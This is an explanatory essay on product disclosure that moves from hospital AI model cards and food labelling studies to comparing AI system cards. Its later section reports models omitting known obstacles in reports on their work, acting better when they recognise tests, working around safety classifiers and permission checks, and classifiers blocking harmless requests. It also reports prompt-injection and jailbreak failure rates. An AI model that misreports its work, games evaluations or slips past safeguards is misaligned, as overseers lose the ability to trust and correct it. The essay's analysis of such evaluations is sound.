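California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In March 2025, about 90 per cent of more than 150 responding members rated transparency about AI as important. That is unsurprising, since the coalition promotes responsible AI and members could call transparency important without committing to anything. The coalition's own model cards are better evidence of demand, because 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, used them.

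WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, opposed changes to the decision-support rules that required the cards, according to TechTarget. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA), whose members include many small hospitals, had backed HTI-1 partly because it improved transparency about algorithms.

### How many hospitals check their tools

The committees exist in some hospitals but not in others. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65 per cent of hospitals in a national survey from 2023, before the mandate, used predictive models. Of these, 79 per cent had models from the company that supplied their record software, the kind of developer that would later have to provide a model card.

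Among the hospitals with predictive models, 61 per cent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they built some of them, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

These figures suggest that some hospitals have staff who could use a card. Staff who already test models on their hospital's own data understand validation results, and could compare the developer's results with their own. They could also skip testing tools that had done badly elsewhere.

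The other 39 per cent of hospitals had more to gain from a card because they had no local test of accuracy, but they may also have been less able to interpret the card. A mandate may have helped mainly the buyers with enough expertise to understand the cards, as in Fishman and Hagerty's model of disclosure. The survey cannot show whether this happened, because hospitals reported on their own practices and had no cards to read at the time.

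Outside tests can lead developers to change their products, as well as influence what buyers choose. California's letter cites a 2021 study in which independent researchers tested a widely used sepsis model on hospital patients, and a 2022 news report that Epic had overhauled its sepsis algorithm after criticism of its faulty alarms. The pressure came from published test results, years before any mandate. This suggests that the performance figures on a card could matter, at least when an expert reads them and the developer did not choose the test.

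### Records that could settle the question

The repeal does not show that detailed disclosures fail to inform hospitals. The agency did not measure whether hospitals read the disclosures or what they bought, and there was no obvious comparison group because nearly every hospital came under the mandate at the same time. Hospitals and vendors hold records that could provide better evidence.

| Record | What it could show |
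|---|---|
| Software logs of who opened a card and when | Whether committee members read it before the tool went live |
| Minutes of AI and purchasing committees | Whether a fact on the card led them to reject, restrict or test a tool |
| Questions to vendors and contract drafts | Whether a card prompted hospitals to ask for more evidence or better terms |
| Vendors' records of withdrawn and retrained tools | Whether vendors fixed weak tools to avoid describing them |

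The unequal treatment that vendors complained about makes it possible to separate the effect of the cards from that of growing caution about AI. Many hospitals considered both tools from certified developers, which had cards, and tools from other companies, which did not have to provide them. Suppose committees rejected 10 per cent of the tools in each group in 2024. If by 2026 they rejected 18 per cent of the tools with cards and 13 per cent of the others, general caution would account for about 3 percentage points of the increase for tools with cards, and the cards for about 5.

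This comparison could understate the mandate's effect, because hospitals that got used to reading cards may have started asking every vendor for one. It could also mislead if the two groups of tools changed in other ways, for example if the uncertified companies improved faster. It would still be far more informative than counting how many nurses opened a card.

### What hospitals now have to ask for

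From 28 December, a hospital that wants the source attributes will have to get them from the vendor. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require all 31 in the purchase agreement, and again whenever the developer updates the model. Developers of certified software have already written cards for their existing tools, so sharing those should take little work. Updating them and writing new ones will take more, and a vendor with a disappointing result has a reason to refuse.

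Large health systems have the bargaining power and lawyers to insist on a model card. A small rural hospital, which got the same card under the mandate without negotiating, may now get none.

Federal rules still require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. The source attributes covered such inputs, and California warned that hospitals would find it much harder to comply without those attributes. A hospital can ask for a list of inputs as a condition of purchase and cite this duty as the reason.

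A contract can also require the vendor to monitor the tool after installation, which ONC's rule no longer does. But hospitals will need their own records, and Nonalgorithmic suggests logging how often staff override an alert or reverse a tool's output. It cites records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the share rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them, which means the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not.

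## How food labels changed purchases and recipes

Nobody measured whether the model cards changed which software hospitals bought. With food labels, economists can compare a product's sales before and after a disclosure, because supermarkets scan every item they sell. Economists can also check whether the manufacturer changed the recipe.

### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket sales data to study salad dressing before and after US nutrition labels became compulsory. The labels had been voluntary until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which Congress passed in 1990 and which took effect in the mid-1990s.

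Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label, but most of the fattier ones did not. As unraveling predicts, the sellers with the best products disclosed first, but the process stopped partway. Fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, so a shopper who took a missing label as a bad sign still could not tell a moderately fatty dressing from the fattiest. When the law required labels on all dressings, sales of the fattiest ones fell significantly.

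The fall in sales could have happened even if shoppers had drawn the right conclusion from the lack of a label. Suppose three unlabelled dressings contain 6, 12 and 18 grams of fat per serving. A shopper who knows these three amounts, but not which dressing has which, correctly expects an average of 12 grams from each. Labelling raises the shopper's estimate for the fattiest dressing by 6 grams, so that dressing loses sales.

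It is harder to explain why the maker of the 6-gram dressing didn't disclose its fat content. Mathios describes labelling as cheap and credible, so cost is a weak explanation. Some shoppers may not have noticed that a label was missing, and others may have wanted a rich dressing and not cared about fat. Either way, the market met most of the conditions for voluntary disclosure, but producers still left out a fact that changed what people bought.

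### Calorie counts on menus

In April 2008 New York City began requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts on their menus. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) used Starbucks sales records to compare shops in New York with those in Boston and Philadelphia, where menus did not change. Calories per transaction in New York fell by 6 per cent, from 247 to 232, a difference of about a teaspoon of sugar. Nearly all of the reduction came from food rather than drinks.

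Starbucks lost no profit on average, and revenue rose at its shops near a Dunkin' Donuts. The estimate is credible because the study had a good comparison group and a very large number of purchases, but it covers only one chain, whose customers may be unusual.

A meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies of food labelling from 11 countries. On average, labels cut people's energy intake by 6.6 per cent and their total fat intake by 10.6 per cent, and raised the amount of vegetables they ate by 13.5 per cent. Manufacturers cut sodium in their products by 9 per cent and artificial trans fat by 64 per cent, the largest effect found. But the sodium figure is based on four studies and the trans fat figure on three. Public campaigns and legal restrictions were also pushing companies to remove trans fat in those years, so labels may not account for the whole reduction.

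### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require warning labels on the front of all packaged foods that exceed set limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. A food gets a separate label for each limit it exceeds. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams.

The Chilean law put a simple warning where shoppers would see it. A determined shopper could already have found most of this information in the nutrition table on the back of the package.

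Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, tracked breakfast cereal sales at Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, from May 2015 to March 2018. The sample covered 524,000 regular customers, who on average bought cereal 11 times and spent $25 on it in the first year. Adjusted for price, sales of labelled cereals fell by 26.4 per cent relative to unlabelled ones after the law took effect, and the gap lasted until the data ended.

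This figure compares labelled cereals with unlabelled ones, so it overstates the fall in labelled sales. When a shopper swaps a labelled box for an unlabelled one, the gap includes both the lost sale and the gained one. A gap of 10 per cent could mean that labelled products lost 5 per cent and unlabelled ones gained 5. The law also applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected shops for comparison. But the two kinds of cereal had followed similar trends before the law, which makes a coincidence less likely.

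### Why surprising labels had the largest effect

To find out what shoppers believed before the labels appeared, Barahona and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time. People's estimates of the sugar in cereals matched the true figures fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, but their calorie estimates were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.26.

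The researchers then divided the labelled cereals into those that people had thought were low in calories and those they had thought were high. Sales of the first group fell by about 40 per cent relative to unlabelled cereals and stayed down. Sales of the second group fell less and recovered within six months.

Bayes' rule explains the difference. Suppose a shopper thinks a granola has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding the calorie limit and a chocolate cereal has a 95 per cent chance. A warning label on each raises both to 100 per cent. The shopper learns a lot about the granola but almost nothing about the chocolate cereal, which they already bought knowing it was probably unhealthy.

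Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, found the same pattern when they compared cereal with soft drinks. People knew which drinks were sugary, with a correlation of 0.94 between believed and actual sugar content, and purchases of labelled drinks fell only about 10 per cent relative to unlabelled ones. The difference between cereal and soft drinks could also have other explanations. Soft drinks are either full of sugar or free of it, so a shopper who wants slightly less sugar has no drink to switch to, while cereals cover the whole range. The comparison within cereal is therefore better evidence that beliefs matter.

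### Switching and reformulation

Cereal makers also changed their recipes, a response to disclosure rules that economists call reformulation. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, eight of them only just. Of the 27 above the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Weighted by sales before the law, the average cereal's sugar content fell by 11.5 per cent and its calorie content by 2.8 per cent.

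Shoppers switched products at the same time as companies improved their recipes, so sales data alone cannot show how much shoppers gained from each change. Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market and ran it three times, allowing companies more freedom each time.

| What changes in response to the labels | Annual gain per shopper, compared with no labels |
|---|---|
| Shoppers' choices only | $0.27 |
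| Choices and prices | $0.25 |
| Choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

With recipes fixed, shoppers switched towards healthier cereals and cut the sugar they got from cereal by 6.8 per cent. Letting companies set prices reduced the gain slightly, because they charged more for unlabelled cereals as demand for those cereals rose. Letting companies change recipes added $0.21, nearly half of the final total, which a study that looked only at whether shoppers read the labels would have missed.

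These sums are small because people spend little on cereal. The sums also depend on the model's assumptions, such as that companies kept the taste the same when they replaced sugar, at a cost of about 4 per cent of the price. In the model, the labels were so crude that they gave shoppers only 8 per cent of what they would have gained from knowing exactly what every cereal contained.

### Beyond breakfast cereal

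Across all food, the Walmart customers bought 9 per cent less sugar and 6 per cent fewer calories per dollar after the law. Customers switching products and manufacturers changing recipes both contributed. These figures compare purchases before and after the law without a control group, so they are weaker evidence than the results for particular products.

Shoppers switched products within a type of food but hardly ever between types. Cereal made up 9.9 per cent of breakfast spending both before and after the law, so people who gave up a labelled cereal generally bought another cereal instead of eggs or fruit. A warning label does not help shoppers choose between chocolate bars when every bar has one. Categories in which nearly every product had a label, or nearly none did, accounted for 59 per cent of spending.

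Manufacturers reformulated products when they could do it cheaply. By 2018, nearly all the yogurts that had been above the sugar limit were below it, compared with fewer than a tenth of the cookies. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a low-cost sweetener, but sugar also gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. When Chile tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019, many manufacturers cut sugar again to get below them, mostly in drinks and yogurt.

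### Restaurant grades and a famous result

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent, using the rest of California as a comparison. For years scholars cited these findings as proof that a simple disclosure could improve public health.

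Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the evidence no longer supported the original health result. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had occurred in Southern California shortly before grading began. They found the same apparent improvement when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

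Suppose a county normally has 100 admissions a year, and an outbreak raises this to 125 in the year before a reform. When admissions return to 100, the reform appears to have cut them by 20 per cent, even if it had no effect.

The reanalysis was about illness, so it does not show that diners ignored the grades. But nobody overturned the original result for 16 years, by which time it was a standard example in the field. A passing event is less likely to explain the Chilean findings on cereal, because it would have to affect labelled cereals, particularly those that people had wrongly thought healthy, just as the labels appeared. Such an event could more easily explain the fall in total sugar and calories.

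### The cycle from buyer to seller and back

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies and described how a successful one works. They call it an action cycle:

1. Buyers notice and understand the disclosed fact.
2. They change what they buy because of it.
3. Sellers notice the change and understand the reason.
4. Sellers improve the product, which changes what they disclose next.

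According to Shen and colleagues, the book found that disclosures are often ineffective or even counterproductive because the information is poor or sellers find loopholes.

The cycle can break at any step. It breaks at the first when buyers don't know the disclosure exists, and Dranove and Jin report that most consumers don't know about hospital report cards. Starbucks customers completed the first two steps, but the company had little reason to take the others, because customers bought food with slightly fewer calories and its profits held up. A Chilean company whose granola lost 40 per cent of its sales relative to unlabelled rivals had a much stronger reason to act. Barahona and colleagues estimate that some cereal companies lost over a fifth of their profits while others gained about a tenth. The companies that lost the most sold products that people had wrongly believed to be healthy.

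Sellers can act before the third step if they can predict it. Chile announced its limits a year before the labels appeared, so manufacturers had time to change their recipes before they lost any customers. The researchers cannot tell how many did, because they have recipe data only for early 2016 and for 2018. US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff suggest in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory labels may at first affect manufacturers' decisions more than shoppers'. A disclosure can therefore improve a product even if few people read it, as long as the seller believes that buyers would react to bad news.

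### Sesame in the bread

Reformulation can also make a product worse. In January 2023 sesame became the ninth major allergen that US food companies must declare. Some bakeries and restaurant chains responded by adding sesame flour to bread that had never contained it.

A bakery that makes both sesame buns and plain buns on one production line has to keep stray seeds out of the plain ones. If thorough cleaning costs $50,000 a year and customers with a sesame allergy bring in $10,000 of profit, the bakery is better off adding a little sesame to every bun and declaring it. The label is accurate, but people with the allergy can no longer eat a bread they used to eat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said that this is legal, although it makes safe food harder to find.

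The same incentive exists wherever a seller finds it easier to admit a fault than to prove its absence. An AI developer that had to declare whether its training data contain personal information would need to search trillions of words before it could answer no. Answering that the data "may include" such information, as OpenAI did in California, requires no search. Once the developer has said so, it has less reason to keep personal information out.

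### Products just below the limit

Under Chile's first sugar limit, a cereal with 22.4 grams of sugar per 100 grams avoided the warning label, just as one with 5 grams did. A company that cut a cereal from 40 grams to 25 still had to label it. Manufacturers therefore focused on products slightly above the limit and stopped cutting sugar once the products were below it.

Reformulation made the absence of a label less informative. In the model, it produced no further gain from lower sugar intake because, although cereals contained less sugar, more of the sugary ones went unlabelled, which raised the average sugar content of the unlabelled group. The model assumes that shoppers did not realise this, since interviews in Chile suggested that people did not know manufacturers were aiming just below the limits.

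A regulator can partly correct for this by choosing a stricter limit. Barahona and colleagues calculate that a limit of 16.5 grams of sugar would be best if companies never changed their recipes, because it separates healthy from unhealthy cereals most usefully. If companies do respond, the best limit is 8.5 grams, and shoppers gain 20 per cent more than at 16.5. But if the limit is so low that almost no manufacturer can meet it, almost every product carries the label and the label becomes boilerplate.

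The limits can also miss what a buyer cares about. Plain oats exceed 350 kilocalories per 100 grams but have no warning, because the law exempts foods without added sugar, sodium or saturated fat. But companies do not seem to have cut sugar by adding more of something else, since the 2025 study found that reformulation usually improved several nutrients at once.

### Who checks the label

All the Chilean evidence on recipes comes from the nutrition tables that manufacturers print on their packages. If some manufacturers reported less sugar than their products contained, the true improvement was smaller than the measured one.

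US experience suggests that checks can be weak. Citing the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, Shen and colleagues report that the labels on 48 per cent of products in a random sample from 1994 misstated vitamin A and C content, that the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, and that both federal agencies responsible for food labels gave up random sampling. Heinzerling's *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law* (2014) argues that the system looks comprehensive but lacks money, is split between agencies with different missions, and defers to the food industry. The Regulatory Review's summary of her argument, *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), adds that the Department of Agriculture apparently also dropped its requirements for laboratory tests.

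GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by Congress's auditors, also reports two injunctions, along with 21 seizures of mislabelled food since 1998. From 2002 the FDA refused entry to an average of about 2,500 imported product lines a year over labelling. So the agency did more than obtain two injunctions, but still not much for such a large market. Between 2001 and 2007 the number of US food companies under its jurisdiction grew from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number inspected fell slightly, to 14,566. Inspectors concentrated on safety, and the FDA had no reliable record of how many labels they had looked at.

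The 48 per cent figure is old, and it tells us little about calories or fat because it covers two vitamins, which are hard to keep constant in food. But newer figures are scarce. *Mind the gaps*, an article in the trade magazine Meat+Poultry, quotes testimony by the same auditors that the FDA had done no random sampling of food labels since 1996. When the labels were new, GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) had already warned that there were too many labels for the agencies' resources. It also noted that companies had wide freedom in how they determined the numbers.

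Consumers cannot sue under federal law over a false label, but competitors can. The juice company POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over the label on a pomegranate drink. A rival has the expertise to test a product, but it has a motive to do so only when the false claim reduces its own sales.

Shen and colleagues conclude from this that a law on AI training data should name one agency to enforce it, fund that agency adequately, and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They find that California's AB 2013 does none of these things. Heinzerling suggests that shoppers treat a food label like a legal document drafted by strangers, mostly for other strangers' benefit, and her advice would suit software buyers too.

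### What the successful labels had in common

Labels changed purchases most when they reported one measurable quantity, such as calories, in the same unit on every product. In those cases, buyers also saw the figure while choosing, had a close substitute available, and bought from sellers who could improve the product at a reasonable cost. The table compares Chile's cereal aisle with the bank's purchase of loan-scoring software.

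| Property | Cereal in Chile | Loan-scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| One measurable quantity | Sugar or calories | Partly: error rates exist, but they depend on who the borrowers are |
| A common unit | Amount per 100 grams | No |
| Visible at the moment of choice | On the front of the box | Only if the bank asks for it |
| Available substitutes | On the same shelf | Yes before signing, but switching later is expensive |
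| A seller able to improve | Yes, for some recipes | Often for error rates, seldom for data already used in training |

The evidence is stronger for some of these properties than for others. The differences between yogurt and cookies, and the lack of switching from cereal to eggs, come from comparisons within one country under one law. The evidence for visibility is also good, because Chile's manufacturers had already printed the same facts on the back of the package. Every successful label used a common unit, but no study here tested a label without one, so the importance of a common unit is an inference.

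Finding a substitute is harder for buyers of general-purpose AI models than for buyers of loan software. When every leading developer says that its data may include personal information, the disclosure doesn't help buyers choose between them, just as a warning on every chocolate bar doesn't help shoppers choose between bars.

AI vendors also have a harder time than food companies telling whether a disclosure affected sales. A cereal company makes thousands of sales a week and can see them drop after a label appears. A software vendor has a few large contracts and may lose any of them over price, features or a salesperson's manner, so it won't know that an error rate mattered unless the customer says so. But hearing this from one large customer may be enough to make the vendor improve the system.

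## Whether buyers can compare published AI safety tests

Chilean shoppers could compare two cereals because every package gave its sugar per 100 grams. AI developers publish far more about their models than cereal makers do about their recipes, but each developer picks its own tests. The main document is the system card, a report on a model's abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic tested this model partly under a framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the card has to serve regulators and the public as well as buyers.

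Suppose the bank has narrowed its choice of assistant to two models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It wants the one that makes fewer mistakes and is harder for an outsider to trick.

### Admissions and padding

System cards contain many admissions that a developer with a better model would not have made. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert something false when the harm seemed low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, when working as an agent, refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model the company evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of system cards, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out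 known obstacles when reporting on its work. The same companies' California statements on training data contained almost no such admissions.

The cards have padding too. Mowshowitz skips the predictable passages that developers seem to include "in case something goes wrong". Lawyers add risk warnings to annual reports for the same reason. But length is not a bad sign here, unlike in the experiment where senders hid a number in a long sum. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of an earlier OpenAI card, Mowshowitz called the card a light read that lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain.

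Nearly all the admissions compare a model with its own developer's earlier models. They could help a bank that already uses Opus 5 decide whether to move to Opus 5.5, but they are much less useful for choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The two developers side by side

Even the main conclusions are hard to compare. The table draws on Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 card and on *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

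| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | On one card with a smaller model, Sol | One model under two names, with stricter safeguards on Fable |
| Biological weapons | Meets the "High" threshold | Does not meet the second threshold, CB-2 |
| Cyberattacks | Meets the "Critical" threshold | Results in a separate chapter from the threshold decisions |
| Automating AI research | Meets the "High" threshold | Does not meet the threshold |
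| Misaligned behaviour | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests | Risk of catastrophe rated "low" |
| Outside testers | Include the UK's AI Security Institute | Include the same institute and METR, a nonprofit evaluator |

The two companies define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks means that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means that it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The bank can't conclude from OpenAI's "Critical" that Astra is more dangerous than Fable, because Anthropic did not apply that threshold to Fable.

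It is also unclear what score would cross a threshold. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to complete biological and chemical research tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, but no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic does not explain which number would have changed its conclusion.

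The September cards for the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, list several of the same tests. The first column of results comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | HealthBench | HealthBench and HealthBench Professional |
| Hacking problems from ExploitGym | Includes a test of whether the model declines a planted shortcut | Tests how capable the model is |
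| Controlling its own written reasoning | Tested | Tested |
| Malicious instructions hidden in documents | Attacks by OpenAI's own program, and an arena run by the firm Gray Swan | An outside benchmark, and attacks on coding, computer and browser use |
| False statements | Conversations in which users had flagged a problem | Factual questions without reference material, and an honesty test called MASK |

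The two cards have no test in common in the last row, which matters most to the bank. A shared test name can also mislead. A high ExploitGym score would be reassuring if the test measured how often a model declined to cheat, but alarming if it measured how often the model broke into software.

### Why the scores resist comparison

OpenAI built its main safety test from difficult conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded well. It also has a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its safety training, which attacking programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they favour any new model over the older ones. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5 per cent of all prompts, but their failures are unrelated. If the developer collects 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0 and the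 new one about 95, though neither is safer. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores are to be expected.

Safeguards also change the results. Many developers run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and can block them or send them to another model. OpenAI ran its main safety tests and its jailbreak tests without these system-level safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for some purposes and the more restricted Fable 5.1 for others, and states which it used each time. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's post, points out that the two are identical apart from their safeguards, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cyber safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. A bank that read only the Mythos score would expect better performance than it would get from the model it could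 buy.

paddo also reports that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model that takes over when a safeguard triggers. A buyer therefore needs test results for the whole product, including the fallback, and a score for the main model alone may be too high or too low.

Test versions change quickly. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and corrected its HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had set up the test incorrectly. The same day, it said it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. It also dropped two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models score almost perfectly on them. OpenAI advises readers not to compare scores directly across cards, including its own.

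Anthropic's tables include rivals' models, but Anthropic generally takes their figures from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. Two scores in the same row may therefore come from different prompts, safeguards and settings. The original Foundation Model Transparency Index took account of this problem, with separate indicators for whether a developer had tested for risks, whether outsiders could reproduce the tests, and whether a third party had run its own.

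**Margins of error** matter most when scores are close. Suppose one model responds safely to a share p₁ of n prompts and another to a share p₂ of n different prompts. The 95 per cent margin on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

If two models score 97 and 95 per cent on 200 prompts each, the margin of error on the 2-point gap is 3.8 points, so the ranking could easily be chance. With 5,000 prompts each, the margin falls to 0.8 points and the gap is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI gives confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak test, and Anthropic mentions error bars for some of its results. If a system card gives neither a margin of error nor the number of prompts, a buyer cannot tell whether a gap this small could easily be chance.

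The most awkward difficulty is that models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI looks for these signs in a model's written reasoning, such as discussion of how it will be graded. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of them than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens with a share a of the test prompts, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate e. Then:

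measured failure rate = (1 − a) × e

If a model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, recognises 20 per cent of test prompts and has a measured misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent, its true rate is 2.5 per cent. If its successor recognises 60 per cent and has the same measured rate, the true rate is 5 per cent. This is why Mowshowitz reads the similar alignment scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. Real models are unlikely to behave perfectly in every test they recognise, so the example overstates the effect, but the measured rate is still too low. This also makes it harder to compare developers, because if two models are equally safe, the one that is worse at spotting tests looks less safe.

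### Which results affect a buyer's costs

The results on weapons and on automating AI research help the public and regulators judge whether a developer should release a model at all. If Mythos 5.2 shortened a biologist's work from 15 days to 16 hours, that is important, but it does not affect the quality of the bank's letters.

These results can still affect the bank through the safeguards they lead to. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. The classifiers trigger more often than those on Opus 5. This could frustrate the bank's security team, though its lending staff might never notice.

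Other results bear directly on what a deployer will have to spend.

| Published result | What it could cost the bank |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra more often omits known obstacles | Staff time to check work that the model reports as finished |
| Opus 5.5 refuses fewer malicious requests as an agent | Misuse by a dishonest employee or an intruder |
| Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in under 0.01 per cent of monitored completions | Tighter access controls and monitoring |
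| GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of hidden instructions in OpenAI's main test, up from 96.23 per cent | Leaked files or unauthorised payments |

The bank has to work out what each figure means for its own use. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, an organisation whose agents produce a million completions a month could see up to 100 such cases. The figure comes from use inside Anthropic, where staff may give the model harder tasks and wider permissions than a bank would.

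The failure rate against hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of 18. However, attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. For security, this cumulative risk is usually more useful than the failure rate for a single attempt. OpenAI also tests resistance to jailbreaks over a series of attempts, and counts a model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

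A published weakness may also affect only some deployers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce how often the model fails to mention obstacles. A bank that builds its own assistant on the model would probably have to write similar instructions itself.

### An outside measure in a common unit

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, puts the same factual questions to every developer's models. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining when it cannot answer correctly. In October and November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

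These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and no developer chose the questions. The comparison is imperfect because the firm ran Astra and Opus at maximum effort and Carbon at a lower setting, but a buyer still learns more about how the models' behaviour compares from these four numbers than from several hundred pages of system cards.

The guessing rate does not measure how often a model is wrong, which also depends on how many questions it answers correctly. If a model answers a share k of all questions correctly and guesses on a share g of the rest, the share of all questions it gets wrong is (1 − k) × g. The two models below are invented, but their guessing rates are taken from either end of the market.

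| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly (k) | 90% | 50% |
| Guesses when it cannot (g) | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 6.2% | 9.9% |

Model Y guesses much less, but its answers are less reliable because it has less factual knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate of zero. Anthropic's September card shows this trade-off in real models. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score, within the margin of error. So the bank should look at accuracy alongside the guessing rate, and decide how serious each kind of failure would be. An invented repayment date in a letter may lead to a complaint, while "I don't know" takes up two minutes of a clerk's time.

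Even the two figures together would not predict the bank's own error rate. The test measures recall of facts, whereas the assistant will work mostly from a borrower's file. An assistant that answers few world history questions correctly could still copy a date accurately from the file. If it tends to guess on the test, it might also guess when a file is missing information, but the bank would have to check.

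Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, make a similar argument about bias. A general-purpose developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and researchers still know little about how design choices affect fairness in any particular use. Raman and colleagues therefore want deployers to run their own rigorous tests and developers to disclose enough for outside researchers to study those effects. They cite speech recognition that works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A single accuracy figure would hide this gap, which would matter more to a court that relied on the transcripts than to a firm that dictated its own memos.

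The bank could test the assistant on 100 old files, removing from each one a fact that the letter needs and counting how often the assistant invents it. If it did so 6 times, the true rate would probably lie between 3 and 12 per cent. That range is wide, but it applies to the task the bank cares about. The outside rate is most useful earlier, when the bank is choosing which two or three models to test. A small credit union that cannot afford its own test may have no better evidence than the outside rate.

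### Labels, cards, audits and resident assessors

The shortest alternative to a system card comes from Perault, in *AI Model Facts*. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in keeping disclosure duties light. The proposed label has six items:

- the date at which the model's knowledge ends;
- its release date;
- the languages it supports;
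- the location of the company's headquarters;
- links to its terms of service;
- results on objective, standardised benchmarks, where these are uncontroversial and easy to produce.

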